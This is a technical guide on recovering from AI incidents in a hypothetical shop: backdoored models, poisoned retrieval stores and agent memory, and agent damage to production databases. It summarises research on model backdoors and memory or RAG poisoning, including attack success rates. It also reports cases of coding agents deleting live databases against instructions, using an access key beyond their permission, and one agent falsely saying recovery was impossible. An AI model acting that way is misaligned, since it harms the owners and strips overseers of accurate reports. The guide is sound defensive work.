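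A repair can make a poisoned model worse. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) reports that removing the influence of selected examples can preserve or strengthen a backdoor. Removal is also not always permanent. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, 2025) examines a related problem in language models from which developers had removed dangerous knowledge. For one leading removal method, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of that knowledge.

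The successful repairs were on image classifiers and small controllers, so they are weak evidence that repair would work on a language model with 70 billion parameters. If the shop has a known-good February model, it has no good reason to put a repaired April model in charge of refunds. Repair makes more sense when no clean version exists and the model can't do much harm, for instance because it only sorts incoming messages.

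### Poison inherited from a supplier's model

If the outside model was already poisoned before the shop fine-tuned it, repeating the fine-tuning on perfect data only produces another poisoned model. The shop needs to start from a different model.

The shop should first ask the supplier which versions are affected and when poisoned documents first entered each training run. If an older version is clean, the shop can download it, check its hash and signature, and repeat the fine-tuning with its stored conversations and code. This usually takes hours or days, because fine-tuning uses far less data than the original training. Copying the weight changes from the earlier fine-tuning onto the clean version is unsafe, because they were fitted to the poisoned model's weights and the result may behave unpredictably.

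A shop that uses a model only through an API can't repair or retrain it, but can switch to an earlier dated version if the supplier still offers one. If the poison was scattered through the supplier's whole training run, no older checkpoint will help, and a corrected model may be months away. A shop using the model then has to move to another supplier's model and adjust its prompts, or have staff approve every refund in the meantime.

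### Models made from the damaged one

Staff may have made several derivatives of the April model by the time they discover the backdoor in May. Each manifest records the hash of the starting model, which helps staff find those derivatives.

| Made from the April model | How the damage can reach it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A version fine-tuned for German customers | It started from the poisoned weights | Repeat the fine-tuning on a clean model |
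| A compressed copy for cheaper machines | It contains the same weights in rounded form | Compress a clean model |
| A small model trained on the April model's answers | The answers may include the bad behaviour | Collect new answers from a clean model and retrain |
| Training data from conversations since 5 April | It includes refunds that the backdoor granted | Leave the agent's replies out |

Distillation means training a small model on a larger model's answers. If none of the questions contained the trigger phrase, the small model's training data may not have included the backdoor behavior. The small model is therefore worth testing, but it isn't known-good. Researchers reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits, such as lists of numbers, when both started from the same base model.

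Staff should replace these models in order, starting with the one the others were derived from. If they rebuild the German version before confirming that its new starting model is clean, they may have to rebuild it again. They should also check whether the April model chose, labelled or rated any training data, because the results stay in the dataset after the model is removed.

### Tests before release

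Replaying, retraining or repairing a model produces a new one, so the old model's test results don't apply to it. The shop could require the new model to pass the following tests before it answers customers.

- **Training data.** The list of files that the run read contains nothing from the suspect source. Staff check this against the locked copies.
- **Known trigger.** The agent refuses the refund in 300 out of 300 attempts with the phrase, including different spellings and positions. If the attempts are independent, this puts the true success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A clean result in 100 attempts would only put it below 3%.
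- **Ordinary work.** The agent gets about 188 of the 200 refund tests right. Chance alone can move the score by about seven either way, so 183 is acceptable and 170 is not.
- **Limits in the complete system.** Connected to the dummy payment service, the agent never refunds more than €200 without a colleague's approval. Haider and colleagues show why accuracy isn't enough. After plain gradient ascent, their charging controller no longer reproduced the poisoned answers and its ordinary accuracy had largely recovered, yet it still drew 115 kW where 27 kW was normal and kept the simulated grid's voltage outside its limits all day. Adding the physical rules to the repair brought the load back to 27 kW.
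- **Further training, for repaired models.** Staff fine-tune a spare copy on a few harmless examples and repeat the trigger test. If the backdoor returns, the repair had only hidden it.
- **Remaining influence, for repaired models.** Staff shouldn't rely on the usual privacy test, which checks whether a model still seems to recognise deleted examples. Most of the eight methods did well on it in the experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues. A stricter test, which looked for traces of faint random noise that the researchers had added to training images, found that none of the methods had fully removed the poison.

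The trigger test and the backdoor detectors must also flag the April model, because checks that miss its backdoor can't show that the new model is clean. If the new model passes, staff write its manifest, lock a copy of it, and mark the April model and everything made from it as unfit to restore.

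## Restoring retrieval stores and agent memory

If the shop restores its February model and every hash matches, but the agent still offers refunds that the returns policy doesn't allow, the fault may be in the text the agent reads. Changing the model doesn't remove a forged document from the retrieval store or a false note from the agent's memory. Deleting that text can fix the agent without retraining.

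### How stored text reaches the model

The software finds the passages nearest to a question and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them (Zou, Geng and colleagues, *PoisonedRAG*, 2024). Anyone who controls one of those passages controls part of what the model reads, almost as if they had edited its prompt.

An agent's long-term memory uses the same kind of search, but the agent also writes to it. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a memory in which each record pairs a past request with how the agent handled it. When a new request arrives, the software finds the records with the most similar requests and shows them to the model as examples to follow.

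*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, assumes that the software reads the memory before each session (one task or conversation) and writes to it when the session ends. A false statement that the agent picks up in one session can therefore affect its work in any later session. The attacker doesn't change the system prompt, the users' requests or the memory software.

An attacker can corrupt a store without having access to it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent saves corrupted text from its tools, such as a malicious web page, as part of its normal work. The owner may not know that the agent saved it. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

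### How few records an attack needs

According to Zou and colleagues, a forged text must resemble the question closely enough for the software to retrieve it, and must then lead the model to the attacker's answer. They wrote each text in two parts, one to meet each requirement. Adding five forged texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions. The simulated attacker couldn't read the store or query the model or the search software.

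A large store gives little protection against forged passages because the model reads only the few that most closely match the question. If the shop's software gives the model five passages, five close-matching forgeries can make up the whole set, whether the store contains a thousand documents or ten million.

Chen and colleagues added a trigger, so the agent misbehaved only when a request contained certain words. They poisoned less than 0.1% of the records used by three agents, which handled driving, question answering and health records. The software retrieved a poisoned record in 82% of attempts, and 63% of attempts achieved the attacker's goal. (The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of over 80%, which is closer to the retrieval figure.) Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%, so the shop's refund tests would probably miss a record poisoned this way.

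*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used just one forged text per question and reports better results than earlier methods. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences, and poisoned memories shifted their answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Poison that arrived through a tool or another agent worked better than poison typed in by a user. These were all experiments, so they don't show how often anyone poisons the stores that companies use.

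### Repairing the store

In the earlier example, somebody added a forged returns policy to the shop's retrieval store on 1 March and staff noticed it on 10 April. Suppose the policy takes up five passages and the shop added 12,000 genuine passages in those 40 days.

1. Stop writes. Staff pause the import jobs and the agent's memory, and keep a locked copy of both as evidence. If the software saves memories at the end of a session, they have to close open conversations without saving.
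2. Find the bad records. The log of a failed conversation should list the passages that the software retrieved for it. Each passage leads to a document, and the document to its source, import job and time of arrival. Staff then check everything else from that source.
3. Remove those records, or return the whole store to its version of 28 February.
4. Make the index match. Deleting a document doesn't necessarily delete its embeddings or saved answers based on it. If staff return to an older index, they also need the embedding model listed in its manifest.
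5. Replay the genuine additions made since 28 February if the store went back to that version, leaving out the suspect source. Corrections and deletions from that period need repeating too.
6. Ask the questions that failed, word for word, in a new session. Staff should look at the retrieved passages as well as the answer, because a model sometimes ignores a bad passage and gives the right answer anyway.

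Searching for suspicious wording is a poor substitute for the second step. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for memory operations, tested ways of cleaning a memory that contained 30 planted entries. It scored each method by

score = 2*EU* / (*E* + *U*) × *R*

where *E* is the share of the poison removed, *U* measures how much useful memory remains, and *R* measures resistance to the poison coming back. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does erasing everything. A method with *E* = 0.9, *U* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.9 would score 0.76.

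Detectors that examined the entries' content scored 0.036. They look for injected commands and leaked passwords, but the planted entries were plausible false facts. Records of where each entry came from worked best. The project designed both the benchmark and the format that did well on it, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The explanation for the content detectors' low score is still convincing, because "we no longer need photos of damaged goods" looks like a normal line in a returns policy.

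For the third step, removing five passages keeps all 12,000 genuine ones but leaves any forgery that staff haven't found. Going back to the 28 February version removes everything added since, including undiscovered forgeries. The embedding model can then process the 12,000 passages again in a minute, at 200 a second. Returning to the old version is usually the better choice for documents, provided the shop still has the originals. If the shop has changed its embedding model since February, it must either use the old model again or spend nearly three hours rebuilding the whole index.

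Agent memory is harder to replay because the agent wrote its own notes, and rerunning 40 days of conversations would produce different ones. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between restoring an old snapshot and making a repair that keeps later valid work. The shop will usually want the repair, which requires knowing what each note led to.

### When the agent has summarised the poison

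Agents condense their notes to save space and then act on the condensed versions. Suppose the shop's agent receives an email, forged to look like a supplier's, that says photos of damaged goods are no longer needed, and the agent saves this as a note.

| Item | Content | Made from | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note, 3 March | "No photos needed for damaged goods" | The forged email | Delete it |
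| Summary A, 8 March | The week's policy changes, including the one on photos | The note and 40 genuine notes | Rebuild it from the 40 |
| Summary B, 10 March | "Customer 4471 gets damage refunds at once" | Summary A | Withdraw it |
| Summary C, 15 March | "Batch 12 lamps are faulty. Refund, no photo needed" | The note and a genuine recall notice | Rebuild it from the recall notice |
| Decision 1, 18 March | Refund of €180 for a broken vase | Summary B | Review it |
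| Decision 2, 2 April | Refund of €150 for a batch 12 lamp | Summary C | Let it stand, since the recall justifies it |

If staff delete only the note, all three summaries remain and the agent behaves as before. Searching the memory for "photo" would find summaries A and C but miss B, the summary that led to the wrong refund.

Staff need a recorded link for every entry in the "Made from" column to find all of this. Without the link from summary A to summary B, they would leave B in use and never find the first decision. Without the link from the recall notice to summary C, they might delete a useful warning and try to reverse a valid refund. They need the links to the 40 genuine notes to rebuild summary A.

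Dates can't replace these links, because most of what the agent wrote after the false note has nothing to do with photos. The software has to save the links whenever the agent writes a summary or makes a decision, since a summary rarely includes its sources. Ding and colleagues cite a finding that keeping an outdated conclusion without its source can be worse than having an empty memory, because nothing is left to correct the conclusion with.

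Staff should withdraw all three summaries before rebuilding any of them. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recommends this order because an agent still working during the repair would otherwise keep using the bad summaries. In the paper's tests, skipping the withdrawal roughly halved the repair time but left every affected item in use until the repair was finished.

### How well tracing works

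Zhao and colleagues also tested six existing memory systems after a stored item was deleted, corrected or made outdated by a change to a tool. The systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use, and more than 92% of the agents' later actions still relied on invalid information. The researchers' own method left none in use, but only because it withdraws everything linked to the bad item. It did much worse when they removed some of the links at random.

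| Links missing | Affected items still in use |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

A missing link matters so much because it hides everything further along the chain. Rebuilding was also less successful than withdrawing. After a deletion, the method produced a valid replacement for 22.4% of the repairable items on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. The shop should therefore expect to lose many summaries permanently.

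Some agents also store skills as small sets of extra weights trained on past work. In one experiment, cleaning the stored text stopped the agent from using outdated items but hardly changed what the extra weights had learned. Retraining only those weights left 83.4% of actions relying on outdated information. Such an agent needs its text cleaned and its extra weights retrained, and those weights need the same care as any other model trained on poisoned data.

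*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a repair also corrects the agent's answer. The researchers built 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support in which a faulty memory had already led to a wrong answer, then compared several repairs.

| Repair | Right answer afterwards | Of those, wrong again on a rerun | Sound memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
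| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | None |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | All |
| Trace links and redo only the steps the answer needs | 85.3% | 26.6% | All |
| Trace links and redo every step that can be repeated | 84.0% | 7.1% | All |

The fourth method has the highest score in the first column, but many of its repairs didn't last. Multiplying the figures gives the share of all cases in which the answer was right both times, which is about 63% for the fourth method, 68% for the language model's judgement and 78% for the last method. The last method needed 24 language model calls per case instead of 5.7, but the extra calls are worthwhile for an agent that pays out money.

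These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers identified the faulty memories for each method, and their agent logged every link. Each result is from a single run. The test also provides little evidence about poisoned summaries, because 141 of the 143 memories that might have needed withdrawing had other trusted support, and the method withdrew none of the 143.

Its check for such support keeps any item with at least one unaffected source, even if that source supports only half of the item. In the shop's case, the recall notice would keep summary C in use, including the false statement about photos. Staff should read any summary that has both affected and unaffected sources.

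Newer memory systems record origins from the start. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores each memory with the agent that wrote it, the route it came by, that agent's trust score at the time, and every later change. An administrator can then isolate everything a particular agent wrote. In the project's own test, an agent that behaved well before planting false notes lost 72% of its trust score. That figure measures detection, and the false notes still have to be removed. *MoM* (2026) keeps a ledger of each memory's origin and status so that an agent can tell which facts currently hold. In any such system, the agent must not be able to edit the origin records, because a poisoned agent could falsify them.

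### Internal state, workflows and outside effects

Few systems can undo any effects of an agent's memory. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. The researchers had searched specifically for work on rollback, so the low number isn't simply an oversight. They call it an estimate because two people classified a sample and agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as offering rollback, but even three times 27 would be a small minority of the 435.

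The 27 works include three different operations.

- Internal-state rollback changes what the agent has stored, as when staff delete the false note and rebuild summary A.
- Workflow rollback deals with a task that is only partly done. If the agent has sent a returns label and reserved a replacement vase, somebody has to cancel both.
- External-effect rollback deals with something that has already happened outside the system, such as the €180 refund. Repairing the memory doesn't bring the money back.

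Ding and colleagues report that rollback of external effects is the rarest of these. They also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. Wang and colleagues have since measured both, but only for the agent's own records and answers.

Buyers of ready-made assistants have fewer options. According to the public documentation that Ding and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT users can view and delete saved memories, but they have to delete chats, files and data in connected apps separately. Such documentation rarely shows which memories derive from which others. A company that can't see those links may have to erase the whole memory to be sure that the poisoned data is gone.

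Whichever repair the shop chooses, it should keep the entry for the €180 refund when it withdraws summary B, or the agent may refund the same vase again.

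## Reversing an AI agent's changes to production data

Repairing an agent's memory helps stop it from repeating a mistake, but the orders it has already changed stay wrong. Staff need to correct them without erasing changes other people have made since. The best-documented incidents are deletions of whole databases, which are simpler in one respect because the loss is obvious.

### Three deleted databases

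In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' apps. He had told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr. The app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote on 18 July that it had worked, in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, and SFist (2025) reported that the data came back from a backup. They may be describing the same restore.

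On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* gives the fullest account, and Fortune (2026) reported the same cause. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages, but Grigorev had left that list on his old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of existing machines. While the agent was removing the duplicates, he gave it the old list for comparison. The agent loaded the list and used Terraform to delete everything on it, including the database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

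An AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026, according to the company's founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, running in the coding tool Cursor, was working in a test environment when a login failed. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting supplier, in nine seconds. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key gave access to the whole account.

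| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's recent backups | Survived, although the agent denied it | Disappeared with the database | Disappeared with the volume |
| How the data came back | Replit's rollback function | AWS found a snapshot that the customer couldn't see | Railway recovered it |
| Time to recovery | Unclear | About 24 hours | More than 30 hours |
| Main account | The customer's | The customer's | The customer's and the supplier's |

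The two accounts of the PocketOS case differ on the backups. Crane says that Railway stored them in the deleted volume. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. In the meantime, PocketOS had put its customers back to work on a three-month-old copy, so someone presumably had to merge the two versions afterwards.

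All three companies recovered, but DataTalks.Club and PocketOS depended on copies they hadn't known about. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume in the same way. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent. A later customer, who had deleted tables inside a database but not the volume, asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. A reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* explained that the safeguard covered deleted volumes and didn't apply here. A company can avoid relying on copies it doesn't know about by keeping its own write-once copies where the agent can't reach them.

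These cases also suggest that staff should ignore what an agent writes about the damage. Lemkin almost gave up on data that he could restore by ordinary means because of what his agent told him. The explanation that Crane treats as his agent's confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model generates such text on request. Staff should first cancel the agent's access and then rely on the supplier's logs and documentation.

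### Snapshots, logs and selective reversal

Databases have an undo command, but it works only until a change becomes final, and software often makes each change final immediately. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a database tool that agents use and found that its updates were already final when it reported them, so the undo command could not reverse them. Three methods remain for reversing a change that is already final.

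**Restoring a snapshot** needs only a copy of the database from before the mistake, but it erases everything anyone has done since.

**Replaying the log**, which suppliers call point-in-time recovery, restores a database to a chosen second. The database writes each change to a log. The recovery software loads an older full copy, applies the logged changes in order and stops just before the mistake. This requires an unbroken log from the time of that copy and the time the mistake began.

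According to Replit's documentation, customers can now restore a live database to any second in the past seven days by default, or 28 days on its more expensive plans. The restore replaces the live data, and the customer can then restore to an earlier point but not a later one. Someone unsure of the exact time should therefore try the latest plausible moment first. Restoring into a separate database is safer still, because staff can compare the two before changing the live one.

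**Selective reversal** puts back the old values only where the agent changed them. It needs a record like this one for each change:

```
time:     14:07:31
account:  support-agent
task:     close abandoned orders, run 2207
row:      orders, number 8812
before:   status = open, version 56
after:    status = cancelled, version 57
```

The database increases the version number whenever somebody changes the row. A repair program can then use a conditional update:

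```
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'open', version = 58
WHERE order_id = 8812 AND version = 57;
```

If an employee has edited order 8812 since the agent did, its version is no longer 57. The command then changes nothing, and the program adds the order to a list for review. Checking the version is better than checking that the status is still "cancelled". If the customer really did cancel at 16:00, the status would still be "cancelled", and a program that checked only the status would reopen the order by mistake.

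Ordinary database logs often lack the old values or the name of the account, so the shop has to set up this record in advance. The database should write the record, and the agent must not be able to edit it, as with the origin records for the agent's memory.

The agent also needs its own account. If it shares one with the shop's website, the log lists the agent's mistakes and customers' orders under the same account. Recording a task number with each change also helps, because staff may want to reverse one run and keep the agent's correct work from the same afternoon. A separate account identifies the agent's changes only if the agent can't access anyone else's keys. The PocketOS agent used a key it had found, which was meant for web addresses, so a log would have attributed the deletion to that key.

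### An agent that cancels 12,000 orders

Suppose someone asks the shop's agent to close abandoned orders, and between 14:00 and 14:20 it wrongly cancels 12,000 orders that are still open. An employee notices at 17:00. Since 14:00, staff and customers have made 8,000 valid changes, each to a different row, including 300 to orders that the agent had already cancelled. The last snapshot is from 02:00, and people made another 5,000 valid changes between then and 14:00.

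| Method | Wrong cancellations reversed | Valid changes lost | Orders left to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the 02:00 snapshot | 12,000 | 13,000 | None |
| Replay the log to 13:59:59 | 12,000 | 8,000 | None |
| Reverse the agent's changes without checking versions | 12,000 | Up to 300 | None |
| Reverse them only where nobody has edited the order since | 11,700 | None | 300 |

The first two methods leave no orders to review, but people have to re-enter the lost changes. At a minute each, 8,000 changes take 133 hours, and customers would have to repeat some of them. The shop could instead restore to 13:59:59 and have software replay the 8,000 valid changes, but the replay would run into the same 300 conflicts.

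A database administrator can find the 300 orders, but the head of customer service, who is responsible for orders, should decide what to do with them because the right answer depends on what each customer wants. Suppose the orders turn out as follows.

| What people did after the agent's change | Orders | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the delivery address | 180 | Reopen the order and keep the new address |
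| Noticed the mistake and reopened the order | 80 | Leave it alone |
| Refunded the customer because the order looked cancelled | 40 | Ask whether the customer still wants it |

The head of customer service can approve one rule for the first 180 orders and another for the next 80, and software can apply both. Only the last 40 need individual attention, which will take less than seven hours at ten minutes each.

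If the shop never saved the old values, it can still get them by restoring a separate copy of the database as it was at 13:59:59. Comparing that copy with a second one from 14:20 shows which rows changed in between. People also made changes in that time, about 890 if their 8,000 changes were spread evenly over the three hours. Unless the agent had its own account, staff would have to pick these out from nearly 13,000 changed rows.

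Waghmare and Sufi tested the same choices on a very small scale. Their conditional updates restored a row's old value only if nobody had changed the row since the agent did. In their text-file tests, restoring the whole file erased a colleague's later work in all eight cases. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the current file kept the colleague's work every time. It removed the agent's edit in the four cases where the agent and the colleague had edited different paragraphs, and left the four where they had edited the same line for a person to resolve. The researchers wrote the test data themselves and never had two people editing at once, so the results confirm how the methods work but don't predict how often they would succeed in a busy company.

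Undoing the latest change can remove the wrong one. In another of their tests, an agent saved a change in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, and then a colleague saved another. A command to undo the latest change removed the colleague's change and kept the agent's.

Selective reversal can also miss changes in other rows. When the agent cancelled the 12,000 orders, the shop's software may have put the goods back on sale, and new customers may have bought them. Those purchases are valid changes to other rows, so the version check finds no conflict. If so, reopening the old orders would mean the shop had sold the same lamps twice. Before reopening any orders, staff therefore need to recalculate stock and decide who gets the last lamps.

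### Messages, payments and disclosed data

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly: somebody recorded the earlier state, the person doing the repair has the right to put it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Restoring a database can't recall a sent email, and an email that a customer has read fails the third condition.

The remaining option is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. The idea comes from databases. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents whose tasks change while they work, traces it to a 1987 paper on "sagas". A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first, in that order.

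Suppose the shop's software reacted to each wrong cancellation as it would to a real one.

| Effect | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 cancellation emails | A correction to each customer | Some have already bought elsewhere |
| Refunds for prepaid orders | A request to pay again | Some won't, and the shop usually can't charge them without consent |
| Parcels stopped at the warehouse | An instruction to release them | Late deliveries |
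| A customer list sent to the wrong supplier | A request to delete it | The supplier has seen the data, and may have copied it |

Nothing really offsets the last effect. If the list contains personal data, the GDPR generally requires the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Compensating actions can cause further damage. If the shop's software emails customers whenever an order changes, reopening 11,700 orders sends another 11,700 messages, so staff should switch off automatic messages first. They should also give each payment request a unique reference that the payment provider recognises, so that if the repair program crashes and restarts, the provider can ignore requests it has already handled.

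Restoring the whole database makes payments harder to sort out. Going back to 13:59:59 removes the orders customers placed after 14:00, but the payment provider still has their money. PocketOS had this problem when it first restored from an old copy. Crane reports that newer customers were missing from the database while Stripe, the company's payment provider, kept billing them. He expected the clean-up to take weeks.

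*POLAR* (2026) describes two research systems that prepare compensation automatically. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans a job, and Stratus keeps a list of executed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse. A compensating action written by a model can be wrong, so the shop would want to test each one before letting the agent use the action it is meant to offset. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that if several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

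Preventing an irreversible action is easier than dealing with its effects afterwards. *Parallax* (2026) recommends that a person approve any external action that can't be reversed. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback screen that, before the user confirms, marks the effects it can't undo. This would help a manager who might otherwise assume that "undo" includes emails the agent has sent.

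Agreeing on which actions need approval is hard. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools and labelled 115 irreversible. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were stricter. A company should therefore rate its own agent's tools, taking into account who receives the results, instead of relying on a published list.

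### What rollback products offer

The backup software company Rubrik announced Agent Rewind in August 2025. It is meant to link an agent's actions to the data they changed and restore that data from Rubrik's snapshots. Its competitor Commvault announced Synthetic Recovery in November 2025, presenting it mainly as a remedy for cyberattacks. Commvault says it removes damaged data from a backup while keeping the good data. Both companies promise something close to selective reversal, but there seems to be no published independent test of how either product handles rows that people have edited since the agent's mistake.

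Replit's rollback runs on databases from Neon. According to Neon, the software loads the code and the agent's memory from a checkpoint, connects them to a copy of the database from the same moment, and lets the user try the result before committing to the rollback. Neon calls this "instant, accurate rollback".

Rolling back also removes valid work, although the preview is useful and the database may well return to the checkpoint accurately. According to Replit's documentation at the time of Lemkin's case, quoted in The Stack, a rollback discarded all changes after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. This hardly mattered for Lemkin, since his database was empty. In the shop's case, an instant rollback to 13:59:59 would erase 8,000 valid changes.

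Replit has since separated development databases from live ones. Rolling back to a checkpoint now restores the code, the agent's saved state and the development database, but customers have to restore live data separately. This protects live data from a careless rollback. However, restoring the live database leaves in place newer code, which may rely on columns the older data doesn't have.

Railway's simpler remedy is to delay deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for those made on its website. Abdelwahab says the company has also delayed the deletion of backups. These changes would have saved PocketOS more than a day, but they would not help the shop, whose agent only writes wrong values into existing rows.

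The Replit and PocketOS recoveries are evidence that suppliers can restore a deleted database, but they didn't test selective reversal, which neither company needed. A buyer can test it by recreating the earlier example. Staff load a copy of the order database, let a test agent cancel 12,000 orders, make 8,000 other changes themselves, and then use the product to undo the agent's work. They count the valid changes that survived and check whether the product listed the 300 conflicts or silently overwrote them. They should also repeat the test with the agent using a shared account, since many companies will have set up their agents that way.

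### Checking that the data is right again

After his restore, Grigorev checked that the main table had its 1,943,200 rows and that students' homework was visible. He has since added a daily test that restores the latest backup to a new database and counts the rows in one table. A row count is a reasonable check after a deletion, but it would not detect the errors in the shop's orders, because the agent changed 12,000 values without changing the number of rows.

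For a stricter check, the shop can compare the repaired database row by row with the copy from 13:59:59. Each difference should match one of the 8,000 valid changes, a decision about one of the 300 conflicts, or a correction that staff made during the repair, such as an adjustment to stock. Any other difference is an error that the repair either missed or introduced. The shop also has to check that the repaired database reflects every valid change, because a missing one won't appear as a difference.

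Several further checks cover what that comparison can't.

- **The agent's other work.** Staff search the record for everything the agent's account changed that day. If it cancelled orders wrongly from 14:00, it may have made a smaller mistake at 11:00.
- **Outside records.** As after ransomware, refunds and payments have to match the payment provider's list. Parcels should match the carrier's too. These records don't come from the shop's database, so a faulty repair can't have altered them.
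- **Stock and totals.** No product has more open orders than units in stock, and no order has two refunds.
- **Copies made in between.** Reports, search indexes and exports from between 14:00 and the end of the repair may contain the false cancellations. Staff rebuild them, and leave the affected conversations out of the next model's training data.
- **A few real cases.** Someone from customer service opens some of the reopened orders, including several of the 300, and checks that they make sense. An order can match the old copy exactly and still be wrong if the customer phoned at 15:00 and nobody recorded the call.

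Staff should keep the separate copy and the agent's change record until customers have had time to complain. A customer whose order is still wrongly cancelled may not notice until the parcel fails to arrive.

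## Restarting an agent from a saved checkpoint

After staff have corrected the orders, the agent may still have half its task to do. Starting again would repeat hours of work and perhaps some refunds. Many systems therefore save agent checkpoints, copies of the agent's conversation, task progress, files or machine state that let it resume. Unlike a training checkpoint, an agent checkpoint normally contains no model weights.

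### What an agent checkpoint contains

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 agent systems and sorted their checkpoints into three levels.

| Level | Examples | What it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, task progress, intermediate results | Files and running programs |
| Files | Cline, Hermes | Project files and part of the task history | Running programs, installed software, files elsewhere |
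| Whole machine | E2B | Disk and memory, including running programs | Records on other machines, outside services |

A framework is the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and keeps track of the task. The LangGraph framework divides a task into steps and saves a snapshot at each one, according to LangChain's *Checkpointers*. After a restore, it reruns the steps that came after the snapshot, including their tool calls. Another framework, CrewAI, saves by default when a task finishes and skips finished tasks after a restore. Neither framework saves the agent's files. If the agent wrote a spreadsheet to a temporary disk that disappeared in the crash, the restored conversation refers to a spreadsheet that no longer exists.

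LangChain warns that reusing a conversation's identifier doesn't by itself resume interrupted work. The developer has to choose between resuming and supplying new input, which LangGraph adds to the existing state.

Cline, a coding agent, saves the project's files after it edits a file or runs a command. Its user can restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves files before it changes them, but leaves out any file over 10 MB and by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. Restoring a checkpoint in Hermes takes the conversation back by only one turn. If the user restores files from five turns ago, the agent still has four turns of conversation about later versions of those files.

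E2B rents out sandboxes, isolated machines in which agents can run programs. Its snapshots cover the whole sandbox, but the developer decides when to take them. A developer can start several new sandboxes from one snapshot, so two copies of the shop's agent could resume work on the same refunds.

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the parts missing from a checkpoint matter. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed, crashed each one once at a random point, and tried to finish it from what they had saved. They ran the test once with the model's recorded responses and once with a live model.

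| What they restored | Tasks solved, recorded responses | Tasks solved, live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |

The live model sometimes detected that something was missing and repaired it. These repairs helped when the model had only the conversation, but seem to have done more harm than good when it also had the files. Restarting from the beginning preserved correctness but raised the median time, relative to an uninterrupted run, to 1.81 times with recorded responses and 1.55 times with the live model.

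### Why a correct restore can still be unsafe

Saving more of the machine reduces these failures, but Wu, Li and colleagues argue that even a perfectly restored checkpoint can be unsafe, because the outside world doesn't roll back with the agent. In plain terms, an agent resumes from a mixture of three things:

resumed state = saved parts as they were + unsaved parts as they are now, or after a restart + the outside world as it is now

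Suppose the shop restores a 14:00 checkpoint at 15:00. The agent's conversation dates from 14:00, some of its files from 14:50 and the payment provider's records from 15:00. All three are genuine, but they never existed together. Whatever the agent carries forward must be consistent with some history that could have happened without the interruption. Wu, Li and colleagues call this requirement execution continuity and identify five ways to break it. The examples below adapt theirs to the shop.

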